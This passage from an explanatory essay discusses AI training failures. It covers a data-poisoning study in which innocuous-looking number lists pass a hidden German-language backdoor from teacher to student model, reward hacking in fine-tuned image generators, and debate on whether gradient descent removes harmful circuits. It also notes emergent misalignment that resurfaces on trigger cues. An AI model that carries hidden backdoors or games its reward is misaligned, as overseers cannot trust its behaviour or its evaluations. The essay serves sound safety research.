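Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly the pull towards the original model discourages attributing the poisoned behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $T \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $T$ to 0.76.

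These values resemble the measured 0% and 72%, but Clarke and colleagues picked the constants for illustration, so the match does not test the model. Better evidence is that the effect disappeared when they removed the names, and when they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions. But the model does not explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes work without any clean ones, or why the choice of optimizer matters. In one set of runs, the German backdoor appeared with the AdamW optimizer but never with plain gradient descent on small batches.

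The number lists contain nothing recognizably German, so someone checking their content would find nothing wrong. The lists work only because the teacher and the student start from the same weights. Imitating the teacher's numbers presumably also moves the student towards the teacher's other habits, much as an altered dog photo moves a network towards mislabelling an otter, except that here nobody had to calculate a gradient in advance.

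The experiments used only small language models, with 4 or 8 billion weights, and poisoned data that researchers constructed. Clean data also do not always strengthen a poison. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents produced a backdoor however much clean data accompanied them, and another study in which clean data nearly eliminated the transfer of a trait. But their results show that simply training a model on suspect data alone and checking whether it misbehaves is not a reliable safety test.

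### Raising a score without improving the image

A flawed objective can point training at harmful weights even when the data are harmless. For example, a trainer can fine-tune a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise, to make its images more appealing. The trainer adjusts the model's weights to raise the score from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which images people prefer. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without the images getting better.

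In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on the names of 45 animals to raise an aesthetic score. The images improved at first, but eventually the model produced nearly the same high-scoring image every time. In a separate test, they rewarded the generator for making pictures of mice, dogs and bears that an image classifier would label as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures.

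The second experiment was a deliberate attack on a classifier, and the first used the same procedure with a different score. Let $x(w)$ be the image that a generator with weights $w$ produces, and $r(x)$ its score. By the chain rule, the gradient that training follows is

$$\nabla_w\, r(x(w)) = J^\top \nabla_x\, r(x)$$

where $J$ records how each pixel changes with each weight. The factor $\nabla_x r$ is the gradient that an attacker would use to raise the score by altering pixels. Training changes the weights so that the generator makes such alterations itself, in every image.

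Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, make this comparison with adversarial inputs the basis of a remedy. They suspect that a reward model is least trustworthy where its score changes sharply with small changes to the image. They therefore replace the score with the lowest score nearby, approximated by one step against the gradient:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| < \rho} r(x+\delta) \approx r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right)$$

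Suppose one image scores 7 but a tiny change reduces its score to 4, while another scores 6 and no tiny change takes it below 5.8. Ordinary fine-tuning favours the first image, but the flattened score favours the second. Kim and Sim apply the same idea to the generator's weights, as in sharpness-aware minimization. The trainer moves the weights and the image slightly in the directions that lower the score, then updates the weights to raise the score at that worse point.

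The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one set of test prompts. HPS is the score the trainers tried to raise. PickScore and ImageReward are other models of human preference that the trainers did not train on. AlignProp, DRaFT-LV and ReFL are existing methods of fine-tuning on a reward.

| Fine-tuning | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
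| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattening | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV with flattening | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with flattening | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

Flattening raised all three scores for every method in the table. The evidence that it did so by preventing reward hacking is weaker, because only AlignProp lowered one of the other scores, and it raised the remaining one slightly. Flattening also raised AlignProp's HPS score by seven points, so part of the benefit may come from more effective training.

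In another run, Kim and Sim found that as the score became sharper, the two independent measures of quality fell, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Sharpness and quality may both have changed simply because training went on longer, so the correlations don't show that one caused the other. In a comparison by 17 people, flattening won 57% to 65% of the votes on appearance and 57% to 68% on how well the image matched the prompt. Kim and Sim say this study is too small to be conclusive.

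Flattening can remove a narrow spike in the score, but not an error that extends over a wide region. Clark and colleagues found that fine-tuning on HPS tended to make images more colourful and less photorealistic. A model they trained on a mixture of scores sometimes added detail even when the prompt called for a simple style. If a reward model gives higher scores to detail everywhere, the scores of all nearby images share that bias, so using the lowest score in the neighbourhood will still reward detail.

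### Does training contain an adversary?

These cases bear on a dispute about whether AI training should be treated as a security problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, had argued that it should. Quintin Pope replied in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that training usually has no intelligent opponent. A computer defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Gradient descent does not adapt in this way, so a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time will not become less reliable with use.

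Pope also points out that neural networks tolerate rearrangement that would make a rocket or an encryption system fail. Swapping nearby layers of a transformer does little harm. Researchers can also fine-tune a model separately on several tasks, record how the weights change each time, and add these changes together to get a model that is good at all the tasks. Subtracting one of the changes makes the model worse at that task.

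The layer swaps were not chosen to cause harm. They resemble the random perturbations that large models survive, and a model that tolerates such changes can still collapse when it loses a single super weight. Arithmetic on weights is more informative, but it supports both sides. Clark and colleagues blended the styles of two fine-tuned image generators by adding their weight changes, and reduced reward hacking by scaling a change down. Directions in weight space can therefore have predictable effects on behaviour, but the rank-one adapters for emergent misalignment show that a harmful behaviour can have such a direction too.

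A commenter on Pope's essay accepted that training is neutral but described it as a search for a program that scores well on a given loss and training set. On this view, the choice of loss and data determines whether the result is harmful, and the commenter thinks most choices would not produce a well-behaved AI. Pope agreed that the laws of training are not adversaries and that the real problem is building an AI that does not exploit its specification. He thinks researchers have made enormous progress on this problem, mainly because large pretrained models already generalize well from limited instructions.

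Searching for high scores can find a reward model's errors even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a reward model is wrong about one image in 100 and gives those images a score of 9, while the best of the others gets 8. If a generator is trained to keep raising the score, and gradient descent can reach the misjudged images, it will eventually produce almost nothing else. The reward model will still be right about 99% of randomly chosen images, but wrong about nearly all the images the generator produces. Pope's argument is therefore strongest for harmful directions that raise the loss, since training favors lower loss, and weakest for those that lower it.

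Pope advises against rewarding an AI for bad actions. He adds that this may be hard, because trainers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know. The image generators illustrate this difficulty. The German number lists present another difficulty, because none of the training examples shows the behaviour the trainer would want to avoid rewarding.

The commenter's position is also incomplete. The commenter explains how a bad loss or bad data can lead to harm, but not how often ordinary choices are bad enough to do so. Most of the experiments above used data or rewards that researchers had selected to produce or study a failure. They show that gradient descent will follow a harmful direction that lowers the loss, but not how many such directions there are in a typical training run.

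### Would gradient descent dismantle a harmful circuit?

A more mechanical argument for optimism is that gradient descent adjusts every weight at once, according to how much that weight contributes to the loss. If a circuit (a group of weights that work together to produce a behaviour) raises the loss, training weakens its inputs, internal workings and outputs together. The circuit also cannot survive by helping now and doing harm later, since each step depends only on the current gradient.

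Suppose a harmful circuit adds $uv$ to a network's output, where the weight $u$ detects a situation and the weight $v$ passes the signal on. If the loss rises by 1 for each unit of this output, the gradient is $v$ with respect to $u$ and $u$ with respect to $v$. If both weights start at 0.5, one gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 reduces each to 0.45, and the circuit's output falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. Further steps keep shrinking the output as long as it raises the loss.

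This argument about loss-raising circuits is good, but real training departs from the ideal. Trainers usually cap the length of the gradient, which can slow the removal of a circuit with very large weights. Batches average over many examples, so a circuit's harm on some can cancel against its benefit on others. In very flat regions of the loss, a circuit could last for much of a training run.

Some researchers have worried that such flaws could allow patterns in a network to sustain themselves. As Pope recounts, one person built an artificial 16-dimensional example in which gradient descent produced such a pattern. Another researcher repeated it with 1,000 dimensions and got very different results, which is weak evidence that large networks are less prone to the problem.

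The argument hardly applies to loss-neutral circuits. If the situation that $u$ detects never occurs in training, gradient descent does not change the circuit, just as it did not change the weight in the earlier example whose input was always zero. For a loss-lowering circuit, the argument supports the opposite conclusion, because the same adjustment of every weight strengthens the circuit. The argument also depends on the network being unable to influence its future training data. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions, a behaviour can lead to experiences that reinforce it.

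A 2026 study cited by Clarke and colleagues fits this division. Further training on helpful, harmless data suppressed emergent misalignment on ordinary prompts, but the misalignment returned when a prompt contained cues from the original harmful training. The later training data may not have included those cues.
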